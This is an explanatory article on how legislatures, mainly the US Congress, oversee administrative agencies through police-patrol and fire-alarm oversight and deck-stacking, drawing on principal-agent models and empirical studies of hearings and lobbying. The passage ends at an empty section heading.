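# Police-patrol oversight, fire-alarm oversight and procedural deck-stacking: how legislatures keep agencies within their mandates

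## What can go wrong when a legislature hands power to an agency?

Legislatures write statutes, and administrative agencies carry most of them out. Officials at an agency such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write detailed rules under a statute, issue permits, inspect and impose penalties. Voters do not elect these officials, who usually know far more about their field than the legislators who gave them their powers. Legislative oversight means keeping agencies within their mandates. Political scientists, most of whom study the US Congress, have described three ways of doing it. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let outsiders detect violations, complain and seek a remedy. In deck-stacking, which comes earlier, it designs an agency's structure and procedures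 so that favoured groups have more influence on the agency's decisions.

### Why legislatures delegate

*Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins's essay on Congress and the bureaucracy, compares delegation to a visit to the doctor. The patient relies on training he or she lacks, and the doctor may send part of the work to a specialist. Legislatures also delegate because they lack time. McCubbins writes that the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 potentially covers some 50,000 chemicals, which the EPA oversees. A legislature that tried to settle the safe handling of each one by vote would do little else. Its decisions would also go out of date, since manufacturers introduce new chemicals and scientists change their minds about old ones.

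Legislatures also delegate for less creditable reasons. Voters may demand action on unsafe food or drugs when members of Congress cannot agree what to do, and creating an agency lets members respond without choosing a policy. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, describes how delegation helps members electorally by letting them claim credit for a popular goal and leave unelected officials to answer for its drawbacks. The motive probably matters a good deal for oversight, because a legislature that delegates to escape blame may prefer not to monitor the agency, unlike one that delegates because it lacks expertise but still cares about the results.

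### Principals and agents

Political scientists borrowed a general theory of delegation from economics. The principal delegates a task, and the agent carries it out. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* applies the theory to cases where the task benefits the principal but burdens the agent, and where the principal cannot enforce the agent's promise of good service both perfectly and without using resources. The principal in the paper is the enacting coalition, meaning the legislators and the president whose agreement produced the agency's statute.

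An agency has hidden information, because its staff know things about pollution and polluters that the coalition does not. It also takes hidden actions, because legislators don't watch how carefully an engineer reads a test result. These do harm mainly because the agency's officials have different aims from the coalition's.

According to McCubbins, trouble requires three conditions: the agent can act without first getting consent, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal lacks an effective check afterwards. When all three hold, the principal suffers agency losses, meaning that the agent makes choices that are worse, from the principal's point of view, than others it could have made. Agency costs are separate and include salaries and the effort of supervision. Closer supervision tends to reduce the losses but raise the costs, so a sensible legislature will tolerate some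 disobedience.

The standard remedy, tying the agent's pay to results and monitoring its work, fits government rather badly. Air quality depends on the weather and the economy as well as on the EPA, so results are a poor guide to whom to reward, and monitoring takes time from legislators and their staffs. Congress also shares the role of principal with the president. The House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree before a new law can override an agency, so an agency that pleases only one of them may be safe.

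### Drift, slack and jurisdiction creep

Drift occurs when an agency moves policy away from what the enacting coalition agreed on. Slack occurs when an agency puts in less effort than the task needs, whatever its policy aims. Jurisdiction creep is drift in scope, where the agency starts to act on matters outside its mandate.

Drift, slack and jurisdiction creep can all occur in the same agency. In an invented example, a legislature sets up a kitchen inspectorate to reduce food poisoning, and the members who vote for it agree that the big restaurant chains should come first because they serve most of the meals. Ten years later, many senior inspectors hope to retire into jobs with the chains, and the inspectorate sends most of its staff to small family restaurants, which is drift. The inspectors must also make a fixed number of visits a week, and some of them fill in the form in ten minutes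 without opening a refrigerator. This is slack, and they might do it even if they agreed with every word of the statute. The inspectorate has also started to fine restaurants for blocked fire exits and unlicensed music, which is jurisdiction creep because neither has anything to do with food poisoning. The exits really were blocked, and a legislator who judged the inspectorate by its number of fines would think it was doing well.

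Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, trace drift to several causes: regulated firms or interest groups may capture an agency, certain kinds of people may seek its jobs with their next jobs in mind, or the way it makes decisions may be biased. Their definition of drift is broad enough to include jurisdiction creep. Other writers also use "drift" for slack, but Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's mathematical model provides a practical reason to keep the two apart.

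In the model, an agency proposes a regulation and an overseer, such as a court, can only accept or veto it. The overseer sees some of the work behind the regulation, such as the written record and the replies to objections. Other work is hidden from it, perhaps including the soundness of the scientific analysis. Where oversight changes the agency's behaviour at all, the regulation gets better, but the agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. If slack is the main problem, society can gain from an overseer more hostile to regulation than the public is, because the agency has to work harder to get its approval, provided the agency does not give up regulating. If drift is the main problem, this kind of oversight helps only when it deters the agency from regulating at all. These results depend on the assumption that the agency and the overseer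 both value better regulation and disagree about how good it must be. They may not apply to an agency whose goals the overseer finds objectionable. Still, a legislature that mistakes drift for slack could easily make things worse by demanding more effort.

### Does delegation amount to abdication?

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a political master facing a trained official is a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master is a king, a parliament or the people. Officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, and they resist a parliament's attempts to find things out for itself. Weber's example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose angry decrees on abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

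Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, take Weber to mean that delegation is equivalent to abdication, because officials who know more than the legislature will do as they like once they have its authority. But Weber left open whether the power of bureaucracy was growing in modern states. He also thought that a constitutional king often had more influence over administration than an absolute monarch, because critics could speak more or less in public under a constitution, while an absolute monarch depended on the officials alone for information. This is close to an argument for listening to outsiders. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, point out that Weber called for a stronger parliament in his later political writings, which suggests he did not think control was hopeless.

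In *The End of Liberalism*, first published in 1969, the American political scientist Theodore Lowi complained instead that Congress was passing statutes with hardly any standards and leaving the real decisions to bargaining between administrators, the relevant members of Congress and organised interests. In a later lecture, *Law vs. Public Policy* (2003), Lowi recalled his early name for this, "policy without law", and repeated his warning against statutes that are merely instructions to administrators. He wanted settled law that citizens could know in advance. Congress could have written clearer rules and chose not to, so expertise is not really the issue here.

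The opposing camp argues that legislators can still screen candidates for agency posts, set budgets and jurisdictions, and reverse a decision by passing a new law. On this view, open conflict should be rare because officials who expect punishment will change course to avoid it. Postell adds that members of Congress constantly try to influence agencies, and that agencies often respond, which is hard to explain if members care about re-election but not policy.

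Rare conflict between Congress and an agency is weak evidence that Congress is in control. Congress may leave an agency alone because the agency has anticipated its wishes or because Congress has no idea what the agency is doing, and an outside observer cannot tell which. A better test is whether agencies change course when Congress's preferences change. Even clear evidence that they do would not answer Lowi's objection. McCubbins concedes that if committee members willingly help an interest group capture an agency, proof of the committee's influence should not reassure anyone else.

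Lupia and McCubbins think both camps assume what they ought to prove. Those who see abdication assume that legislators cannot learn what the experts know, while those who see control assume that legislators with the power to punish know when to use it. But the power to cut a budget does little for a legislator who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. Lupia and McCubbins argue that as long as a legislature keeps its powers of reward and punishment, delegation becomes abdication only when officials hide so much that legislators cannot separate helpful actions from harmful ones. This seems a more useful way to put the dispute, since the answer can differ from one agency to the next and researchers can investigate each case.

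### Where the information comes from

In Lupia and McCubbins's account, a legislator can learn about an agency from direct monitoring, the agency's own report, or the report of a third party who knows the facts.

Direct monitoring gives legislators first-hand knowledge but takes time from their other work. Members or their staff could follow the kitchen inspectors on their rounds, but the legislature set up the inspectorate precisely so as not to do this work itself. Reading the agency's own report takes little effort, and the report comes from the people who know most, but they also have something to hide. An annual report that counts visits would not mention the refrigerators that inspectors left unopened.

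Listening to third parties also takes the legislator little effort, and they may not share the agency's reasons for staying silent. But they have their own interests. The owner of a dirty restaurant will complain about harassment at least as loudly as the owner of a clean one, and a legislator who hears both has no obvious way to tell which restaurant is clean. Lupia and McCubbins argue that legislators can sometimes give informants a reason to tell the truth.

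Police-patrol oversight is direct monitoring. Fire-alarm oversight usually means relying on third parties, but in their model Lupia and McCubbins also count an agency's report on itself as a fire alarm.

### Control before and after the act

Ex ante control consists of the limits legislators set before an agency acts, through statutory detail, structure and procedure. Ex post control consists of monitoring, reward, punishment or reversal afterwards. Deck-stacking is ex ante and police patrols are ex post. Fire alarms involve both, because complaints usually come after the agency has acted, but the right to complain and access to the necessary information must exist beforehand. The two kinds of control also affect each other, since an official who expects a budget cut next year as punishment has a reason to comply this year.

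Most of the evidence on these methods comes from the United States and involves the same few institutions. Congressional committees, each with its own policy area, hold hearings, question officials and shape budgets and new legislation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), known until 2004 as the General Accounting Office, audits and investigates agencies for Congress. Inspectors general audit and investigate the department or agency they work in, and report to both the head of that organisation and Congress.

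The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets general rules for how federal agencies make decisions. Under its best-known procedure, notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments before adopting it. McCubbins notes that the Act also requires agencies, among other duties, to address the evidence explicitly and explain how it supports their decision. Lawyers usually defend such rules as fair. McCubbins also sees a political use for them, because an agency that must announce its plans cannot easily put a policy into force before Congress hears of it. Affected groups also learn of the plans early enough to take their objections to a member of Congress while the rule is still a draft.

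Courts enforce these duties through judicial review, usually when someone affected by a decision sues. Under the APA they can strike down a rule they find "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice pushes agencies to show their reasoning. This shifts some of the work of supervision from legislators to judges and litigants. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson note that judicial review is a crude tool, because a court can block a rule but generally cannot write a better one or change the agency's budget, and people who sue to force an agency to act seldom win.

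## What are police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight, and which does Congress use?

In the 1960s and 1970s, political scientists who followed a few congressional committees concluded that members spent too little time on oversight to influence what agencies did. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics had noticed only one kind of oversight, and that Congress had good reasons to prefer another. Morris Ogul had come close to this idea in 1976. According to *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, a study of House investigations, Ogul observed "latent" congressional influence where critics saw only inactivity.

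### The argument of McCubbins and Schwartz

Police-patrol oversight is centralised, active and direct. A committee that oversaw the invented kitchen inspectorate this way might send its staff to revisit forty restaurants picked at random from last year's inspection records. Fire-alarm oversight relies on other people to monitor the agency. The legislature might require the inspectorate to publish its reports, let restaurant owners challenge fines in court and give diners somewhere to complain. The committee can then wait until someone objects, and the courts will settle some objections that never reach the committee.

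Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the three assumptions behind McCubbins and Schwartz's argument. The technological assumption is that Congress has both kinds of oversight available. The motivational assumption is that members want re-election, so they seek credit from potential supporters and try to avoid blame. The institutional assumption is that executive agencies act as agents of Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that members prefer fire alarms to police patrols, that Congress does not neglect oversight, and that fire alarms secure better compliance with its goals.

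If alarms take less of legislators' time and resources than patrols, it follows fairly directly that legislators will prefer them. On patrol, a member spends time on decisions that may have harmed nobody, or nobody whose support the member wants. A person who complains already has a grievance, has found the problem without using the member's staff, and will remember who helped. Citizens, interest groups and courts do the searching instead, so an alarm system may take little of Congress's time and resources but a lot of other people's.

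The claim that Congress does not neglect oversight needs more support. As Magazinnik summarizes the argument, members will keep overseeing agencies because monitoring through alarms benefits them and takes almost no effort. But acting on a complaint, unlike hearing one, may take a lot of work. Even if every member wants the EPA to be well supervised, each may hope that a colleague will do the work, so Congress as a whole may not do it.

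Reasoning from the assumptions can't settle the claim about compliance. The argument for it, as reported in Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, starts from the vagueness of statutes. If the law tells kitchen inspectors to impose "reasonable" fines, a committee aide who reads a sample of fines will struggle to say which ones break the law. A complaint at least identifies a decision that someone objects to and the people it harmed.

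This claim is partly circular. If a violation is whatever provokes a complaint, alarms catch nearly all violations by definition, and harm to people who never complain does not count. With an independent standard of what Congress wanted, the claim becomes empirical. It then depends on whether victims notice the harm and whether their complaints are truthful, a problem that Lupia and McCubbins (1994) took up in *Learning from Oversight*. It also depends on whether agencies change course when Congress intervenes.

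All of these conclusions assume that agencies are Congress's agents. Using a survey of federal executives, Clinton (2014) found that Congress had less influence on agencies, relative to the White House, where more committees were involved. Spreading oversight of an agency across many committees gives more members a chance to claim credit, but it may leave Congress less able to respond as a body. The pursuit of credit, which McCubbins and Schwartz treat as the main motive for oversight, may therefore also weaken it.

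Rachel Potter objects in *Bending the Rules* (2019), as Magazinnik also does in presenting her argument, that agencies do not just take orders. They often move first, and they can arrange their own procedures to suit their aims. Potter's example is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The law ran to more than 2,400 pages but did not settle whether insured women would have to pay towards contraception, and the Department of Health and Human Services settled that by rule.

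### Sorting the devices

Police patrols in Magazinnik's lecture include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. Fire alarms include access to information, standing (the legal right to challenge decisions in court) and help for affected people to act together. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm*, suggest that the notice of proposed rulemaking, the first step in notice and comment, is perhaps the most common fire alarm. The table sorts other devices into the same two categories according to who normally finds the problem.

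| Device | Who normally finds the problem | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Routine hearing on an agency's work | Committee members and staff | Police patrol |
| Audit or staff study on a subject the committee chose | Auditors or staff | Police patrol |
| Reading proposed rules as agencies publish them | Committee staff | Police patrol |
| Casework (helping a constituent who has trouble with an agency) | The constituent | Fire alarm |
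| Standing to sue | The person or group affected | Fire alarm |
| Disclosure rules and notice of proposed rules | Anyone who reads the disclosures | Fire alarm |
| Report that a statute requires from the agency | The committee, or outside groups if the report is public | Either |
| Appropriations rider (a condition attached to an agency's funding) | Nobody: it corrects or punishes | Neither |

The last row matters because many lists of oversight methods mix ways of finding a violation with ways of responding to it. *Congressional Administration* (Beermann 2006) lists riders, earmarked funding, more precise legislation and the Senate's consent to appointments alongside hearings and casework. Congress can use a rider to respond to a violation found by either a patrol or an alarm, so a count of riders doesn't show which of them it prefers.

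Hearings are harder to classify than the table implies. Suppose a trade association complains about an EPA rule and a committee calls the agency's head to testify. An outsider found the problem, so the hearing is a response to an alarm. If the members then question the agency about six other rules that nobody complained about, they have started a patrol. A committee that already knows all it needs to may instead hold a hearing as a threat. In the model in *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, a committee uses a hearing to show the agency how likely the committee is to go to the trouble of drafting and passing a bill to overrule it.

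A GAO study has the same ambiguity. Selin and Moore (2023) explain in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that the law requires the GAO to evaluate a programme when either chamber or any committee asks. The auditors' work looks like a patrol, but the committee may have asked for it because one member's constituents were angry, and the published report might not mention them.

Selin and Moore also describe an inquiry that began after the news organisation ProPublica revealed, in July 2019, a secret Facebook group for about 9,500 current and former border agents, some of whom joked there about migrants' deaths. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform investigated but never held a hearing on it. Its staff went through posts and emails and drew on reports by an inspector general and information from the GAO. Over two years later they reported that the agency had known about misconduct in the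 group for years. The journalists were sentinels, people outside the legislature who can observe an agency and raise an alarm. Yet the case fits the 1984 definition of a fire alarm only loosely, because Congress had not set up the channel they used. Much of the staff's later work was also patrol work.

For most purposes, then, it seems better to classify an inquiry by what prompted it than by the oversight device used. Unfortunately, researchers have mostly counted devices.

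### How much oversight does Congress do?

Most of the evidence comes from hearings, because they are public and easy to count. MacDonald's *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy* reviews the earlier counts. Joel Aberbach found that oversight increased substantially from the mid-1970s, and in a follow-up study he found similarly high levels into the late 1990s. Robert McGrath's count for 1947 to 2006 fluctuates more and collapses by 2006 to levels last seen in the late 1960s. A later series shows a rebound in 2007–08 to the highest level since 1947. These figures weaken the complaint that Congress neglected oversight. To a lesser extent, they also weaken McCubbins and Schwartz's account, which explained why Congress did so little patrolling but appeared about a decade after committees had begun to hold many more oversight hearings.

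Most such counts treat any hearing that is not about a bill as oversight. MacDonald checked this by reading the chair's opening statement in 365 randomly sampled non-legislative hearings of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce from 1969 to 2018. The committee's jurisdiction is unusually wide. In 46% of the hearings the main purpose was to examine an agency's decisions, and in another 7% an agency was a secondary subject. About 45% involved no oversight, including one from the late 1980s on the price of car insurance, which no federal agency regulated. In the other 2% the committee was promoting a programme it liked.

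Reading transcripts of all the committee's more than 2,700 non-legislative hearings in those fifty years would have taken too long, so MacDonald looked for a substitute measure. The number of executive-branch witnesses worked well. In a statistical model of the 1987–88 hearings, increasing that number from three to six raised the estimated probability that a hearing was mainly about oversight from 0.43 to 0.62.

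By this measure the committee's oversight peaked in the late 1970s, began to fall in the late 1980s and dropped again in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut committee staffs in half. After the mid-1990s the committee held more non-legislative hearings, but fewer officials testified. The share of hearings with no executive-branch witness was under 20% until the early 1980s, about 30% in 2005–06 and almost 60% in 2017–18. The committee also seems to have put less effort into the oversight hearings it held. Hearings on the Clean Air Act in the 1970s usually had at least six agency witnesses, while those after the early 1990s had four or fewer.

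These results cast doubt on the inference in Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* that committees are exercising more of their influence through oversight. Brookings bases this on the number of non-legislative hearings, which has stayed roughly constant since the 1980s while their share of committee activity has grown. At Energy and Commerce, at least, a steady number of such hearings would have hidden a long decline. However, MacDonald studied only one committee, and a committee can also question officials in private or by letter.

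Selin and Moore studied documents as well as hearings from 1999 to 2021 for the House and Senate committees with the broadest oversight powers, House Oversight and Reform and Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The GAO gave them a list of 6,248 documents it had sent to the two committees. Congress has no reliable catalogue of its oversight reports, so they searched websites and archives and collected 744 reports that the committees had produced themselves. The committees held 3,061 oversight hearings over the same period, under a broad definition that included hearings about private companies.

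Only about 42% of the committees' own reports had any connection with a hearing, so a researcher who counted only hearings would have missed most of them. Some were very short, including a single page on the Energy Department's plan to buy $13,000 treadmills so that couriers of nuclear materials could train to run a mile. About 39% of the reports came from staff of both parties working together, which doesn't fit the view that oversight is mainly a partisan weapon.

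These totals need careful interpretation. A committee may need to write only one letter to get a GAO document, whereas a committee staff director quoted by MacDonald estimated that one hour of hearings takes about 100 hours of staff time to prepare. GAO documents have also become less common. The House committee received an average of 271 a year under Dan Burton, its chair at the start of the period, and 87 a year in the last Congress studied. Selin and Moore suggest that committees may now get more of their information from journalists and watchdog groups. If so, some of the decline could reflect a move from police patrols to fire alarms, although their data can't show this.

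### Patrols or alarms?

Steven Balla and Christopher Deering examined Congress's supposed preference for fire alarms in a 2013 article. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite that article among the evidence that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. They also describe how committees respond to alarms from dissatisfied groups, often to look good to those groups and to constituents. Committees evidently use both kinds of oversight, but it remains unclear how much they use each.

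Beermann thinks the evidence goes against McCubbins and Schwartz. If members have the strongest reason to act when a constituent raises an alarm, most oversight should follow alarms, but Congress routinely does a great deal of formal and informal oversight that isn't prompted by any particular alarm. This is strong evidence against reading the 1984 paper to mean that Congress hardly patrols. It is weaker evidence against the claim that members prefer alarms, because a member who prefers alarms may still find some patrols worthwhile. For instance, a committee chair with a large staff and an interest in nuclear waste might investigate it without any prompting.

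Bevan, Jennings and Pickup provide indirect support for Beermann. They looked at the subjects of US congressional hearings from 1956 to 2011 and of 8,381 British parliamentary committee reports from 1997 to 2014. They compared these with measures of how bad each problem was and with surveys of what the public thought most important. On most issues in both countries, committee attention followed the severity of the problem as well as public concern. Committees therefore seem to do more than wait for voters to get upset. But worse problems also produce more complaints from the people and groups directly affected, so a committee that relied only on those complaints would also pay more attention as problems got worse.

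Elaine Kamarck's view is almost the opposite of Beermann's. According to LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office*, she argues that Congress still reacts to scandals in agencies but has become less willing to look for trouble in advance. Both could be right, since Congress could patrol less than it once did and still patrol a great deal. MacDonald's figures for Energy and Commerce are consistent with Kamarck's account, but they measure attention to agencies in general and would also fall if the committee answered fewer alarms.

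Congress's own records probably understate how often fire-alarm oversight happens. It can work without a committee meeting, as when a company sues the EPA or an environmental group persuades it to change a draft rule, and hearing transcripts would miss such cases. A fair comparison with police-patrol oversight would have to include lawsuits, public comments and casework, and trace each hearing or audit back to whatever prompted it. Without that comparison, the evidence is good enough to reject the old claim that Congress simply ignores agencies, but not to show that Congress relies mainly on fire alarms.

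### Who answers an alarm?

McCubbins and Schwartz wrote more about why outsiders raise alarms than about what members of Congress do next. Hall and Miler point out that a legislator who wants to challenge an agency has to learn the subject well enough to be taken seriously, with limited staff and time. The reward may also be small, because voters who benefit from a better rule are unlikely to trace it to their representative. Selin and Moore cite newer research in which constituents did reward legislators for visible oversight, whatever their party, so the incentive may be stronger when the oversight is public.

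Hall and Miler argue that interest groups reduce the work oversight requires of legislators. A group that raises an alarm also supplies information, analysis and labour to legislators who already agree with it. They call this help a subsidy, to distinguish it from persuading legislators to change sides and from buying their help with campaign money.

They tested the idea on an EPA proposal from late 1996 to tighten the national air-quality standards for ozone (smog) and particulate matter (soot). Medical experts testified that stricter limits would help children with asthma and older people with heart or lung disease. Industry groups warned Congress of high costs and lost jobs, and disputed the science. Hall and Miler studied the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, the main House committee with authority over the standards. They measured each member's effort by counting the substantive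 points he or she made for or against the proposal in letters to the EPA and in five hearings. Members made between 0 and 40 points against it and between 0 and 22 in favour.

To measure lobbying, Hall and Miler interviewed 15 of the principal lobbyists, six who supported the proposal and nine who opposed it. The lobbyists estimated how often they had spoken to each committee member or the member's staff about the rule. Industry lobbyists reported about twice as many contacts as the health and environmental groups.

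Hall and Miler found that lobbyists on both sides concentrated on their allies. To avoid counting members whom lobbyists had won over as existing allies, they used private files from the health and environmental coalition, which had rated each member's likely support more than a month before the lobbying began. The coalition contacted its allies more than twice as often as uncommitted members and over four times as often as opponents. Industry lobbyists contacted theirs over three times as often as uncommitted members and almost six times as often as opponents. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lobbyists mainly try to change minds.

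Members whom friendly lobbyists contacted more often made more points for their side. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical supporter of the proposal would make about one point in its favour with no contact from the coalition, and almost four after 30 contacts. A typical opponent would make 2.5 points against it with no contact from industry, about four after 30 contacts, and 12.5 after 80. Industry contacted each of nine members 30 or more times, while the coalition contacted only one member more than 30 times. Lobbying had a larger effect on committee leaders, and the chairs of both subcommittees involved sided with industry.

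Campaign money did not explain the pattern. Contributions did not make industry's friends more active or its opponents quieter, even though more than half of the committee's members had received at least $30,000 from industry groups in the previous election cycle, and one had received $153,000. The lobbyists' accounts fit the idea of a subsidy better. They described compiling data and drafting questions for hearings, and one recalled "panic calls" from young congressional staff who needed a question for their member to ask.

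The results for voters were weaker. Among members inclined to oppose the proposal, those from more polluted districts criticised it less. But members with many manufacturing jobs in their districts were not noticeably more active against it, even though the rule threatened to raise those employers' costs. Organised groups with lobbyists in Washington seem to have been more effective at raising the alarm than voters in the affected districts.

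Hall and Miler describe their study as exploratory, and the proposal they studied attracted far more attention than most rules do. With only 51 members, the estimates for very heavy lobbying must depend on a few people. Lobbyists might also have lobbied the members they already expected to be most active, which would make lobbying look more effective than it was. Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign of it, though a test on such a small committee could miss a moderate bias. They measured what legislators said to the EPA, which does not necessarily change a rule. President Clinton approved the new standards in June 1997 despite industry's lobbying advantage.

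Even so, the study indicates that fire alarms save legislators effort only if somebody else does much of the work of responding, and the groups best able to do that work are usually the ones with the most money. In the kitchen example, a restaurant chain could send a committee a legal brief and twenty questions for the chief inspector, while a family restaurant with the same complaint could send a letter. The committee would receive both complaints but find it much easier to act on the chain's.

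Napolio and Rezaee (2023) find that ideological extremists do a disproportionate share of on-the-record oversight, and they expect this to affect who acts on an alarm. An agency in trouble may therefore hear mostly from members whose views are far from those of the typical legislator and of the coalition that passed its statute. Napolio and Rezaee also credit extremists with much of the detailed examination of programmes that critics want to see more often.

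## When does a complaint tell the overseer the truth?

A committee that hears from both the restaurant chain and the family restaurant still has to decide whether to believe them. Acting on every complaint would punish some officials for doing their jobs, while ignoring them all would defeat the purpose of fire-alarm oversight. Lupia and McCubbins built a mathematical model to work out when an overseer can learn from someone who may be lying.

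### A sentinel who may lie

In the model, policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. Each player has an ideal point and wants the outcome to be as close to it as possible. The agency has proposed a new policy, and the legislature must either accept it or keep the status quo. The sentinel knows where both policies lie, but the legislature knows only where the status quo lies.

The sentinel moves first and tells the legislature, truthfully or not, that the proposal is better or worse for it than the status quo. With some fixed probability, an outside verifier then reveals the proposal's true position, and a sentinel who has lied incurs a penalty. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself, which amounts to a small police patrol. Finally, it accepts or rejects the proposal.

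Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that help the legislature learn: similar interests, a penalty for lying, a chance of verification, and costly action. Except in extreme cases, none of them is necessary or sufficient alone. But if all four are missing and a patrol is too expensive, the legislature learns nothing and delegation amounts to abdication.

In the simplest case, the legislature is certain that the sentinel wants the same outcome and can believe what it says. If the legislature is certain that the sentinel wants the opposite outcome, it should ignore the sentinel unless something else deters it from lying.

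A penalty works less directly. The sentinel will lie only if it would gain more than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. When the sentinel says "better", the legislature still can't be sure that this is true, but it can rule out lies that would gain the sentinel too little, such as passing off a proposal slightly worse than the status quo as an improvement. Verification raises the expected penalty, and sometimes also shows the legislature whether the proposal is better.

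In the model, costly action mostly means action by the agency. Drafting a rule takes staff and money, so an agency that drafts one must expect it to change policy noticeably. The legislature can infer that the change is fairly large, but not whether it will like the change.

### The example in numbers

The worked example in Lupia and McCubbins's appendix can be applied to the kitchen inspectorate, with the line measuring how strict inspections are. The legislature's ideal point is 0.5, the status quo is 0.2, and the inspectorate prefers 0.1. The legislature believes a proposal is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line.

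Suppose first that proposals cost nothing and there is no sentinel. The inspectorate proposes 0.1. The legislature calculates that a random point on the line is on average 0.25 from its ideal, while the status quo is 0.3 away, so it accepts. The new policy is actually 0.4 from its ideal, which leaves the legislature worse off than under the status quo.

Now suppose that making a proposal costs the inspectorate 0.05, in the same units. Moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1 gains it 0.1, so it still makes the proposal. The legislature can rule out any proposal between 0.15 and 0.25, because so small a change wouldn't justify the cost. But the remaining possibilities are still only about 0.244 from the legislature's preferred policy on average (the article gives 0.238, which is the figure for a cost of 0.1), so the legislature makes the same mistake. A cost of 0.1 or more would have stopped this proposal,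 but it could also stop useful proposals from an agency whose aims the legislature shared.

The next case adds a sentinel, such as a restaurant trade association, whose ideal point is also 0.1. The legislature doesn't know this. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the association shares its ideal of 0.5 and a 20% chance that it sides with the inspectorate. The association says that the proposal is better than the status quo. This makes the legislature more confident but no better informed. It now expects to end up only 0.167 from its ideal, so it accepts the proposal and again ends up 0.4 away.

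Finally, suppose the association faces an expected penalty of 0.1 for lying. This equals what it would gain from the lie, so lying is no longer worthwhile. The association admits that the proposal is worse, and the legislature keeps the status quo.

So the penalty for a lie has to be in proportion to what the sentinel stands to gain from it. If a legislature expects to expose only one lie in ten, the penalty must be ten times the gain. Even then, the legislature benefits only modestly. It avoids a loss but stays at 0.2, because it can only accept or reject what is proposed, and nobody has proposed 0.5.

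Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, doubts that this example represents regulation well. The legislature in the example is unsure whose side the sentinel is on, but Congress usually knows what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association want from air-quality rules. It may know less about what the current rules do. Bawn also expects interest groups to hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency, since legislators have to balance the winners from regulation against the losers. If so, Congress can seldom find a sentinel that shares its interests, and must rely mostly on the penalty and the chance of verification for truthful complaints.

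Lupia and McCubbins think these conditions often exist in Washington. Lobbyists compete for a few minutes of a member's time, and a group that misleads a member may not get another meeting. The GAO and rival groups can check claims, which is one reason to have several opposed groups monitor an agency. A person who wants to sue an agency must generally show actual damage and pay for the case. Paying for a lawsuit is good evidence that the plaintiff cares about the decision, but weaker evidence that the agency broke its mandate.

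### How often is a complaint right?

The model deals with one proposal at a time. An overseer who receives thousands of complaints also has to consider how common violations are. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 5% of them, or 500, break its mandate. Suppose also that sentinels complain about 90% of the violations and 10% of the sound decisions. The same arithmetic applies to any complaint system, whatever its rates.

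| Case | Complaints about violations | Complaints about sound decisions | Share of complaints that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Sentinels complain about only 1% of sound decisions | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| Sentinels complain about every violation | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| Only 1% of decisions are violations | 90 | 990 | 8% |

At the starting rates, two complaints in three are mistaken, even though sentinels are nine times as likely to complain about a violation as about a sound decision. Sound decisions are so common that even a low rate of false complaints produces more false complaints than true ones. Cutting false complaints therefore helps much more than catching the last few violations. The bottom row shows that the better an agency behaves, the less likely each complaint against it is to be true.

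Complaints can be very useful even when only 32% of them are right. If the overseer checks all 1,400 decisions that drew a complaint, it finds 450 violations. A patrol that checked 1,400 decisions at random would find about 70. Whether the fire alarm is worth having depends largely on how much each check costs and on what happens to the official while the complaint is pending.

### When honest sentinels complain too much

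Even truthful complaints can leave the overseer without enough information. In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014) modelled a higher court that oversees a lower one with the help of a whistleblower, such as a dissenting judge or an interest group that files a brief. The higher court learns the facts of any case it reviews, so a false alarm would achieve nothing and the whistleblower never raises one. But the alarm does not reveal how serious a violation is.

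A whistleblower who objects only to gross violations gives the higher court a strong reason to take the case. If she starts objecting to minor ones as well, the cases she flags become less serious on average. Because review takes time, the higher court then reviews a smaller share of them, so the lower court disobeys in some cases where it would previously have complied. Greater willingness to object therefore increases compliance up to a point and then reduces it. When compliance is at its highest, she never objects, because the lower court complies in every case where she would.

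Extreme sentinels are the most likely to go past that point. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare them to the boy who cried wolf. But Beim and colleagues found that even a whistleblower with the same preferences and costs as the higher court objects too often, because she judges each case on its merits and ignores how each additional objection makes the others less credible.

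The result depends on the overseer being unable to tell a serious complaint from a trivial one before reviewing it. A committee that can see photographs of the kitchen has less of this problem. Where the overseer can't tell them apart, making complaints somewhat harder to file might improve compliance, but this would be risky if it deterred the people with the best grounds to complain.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

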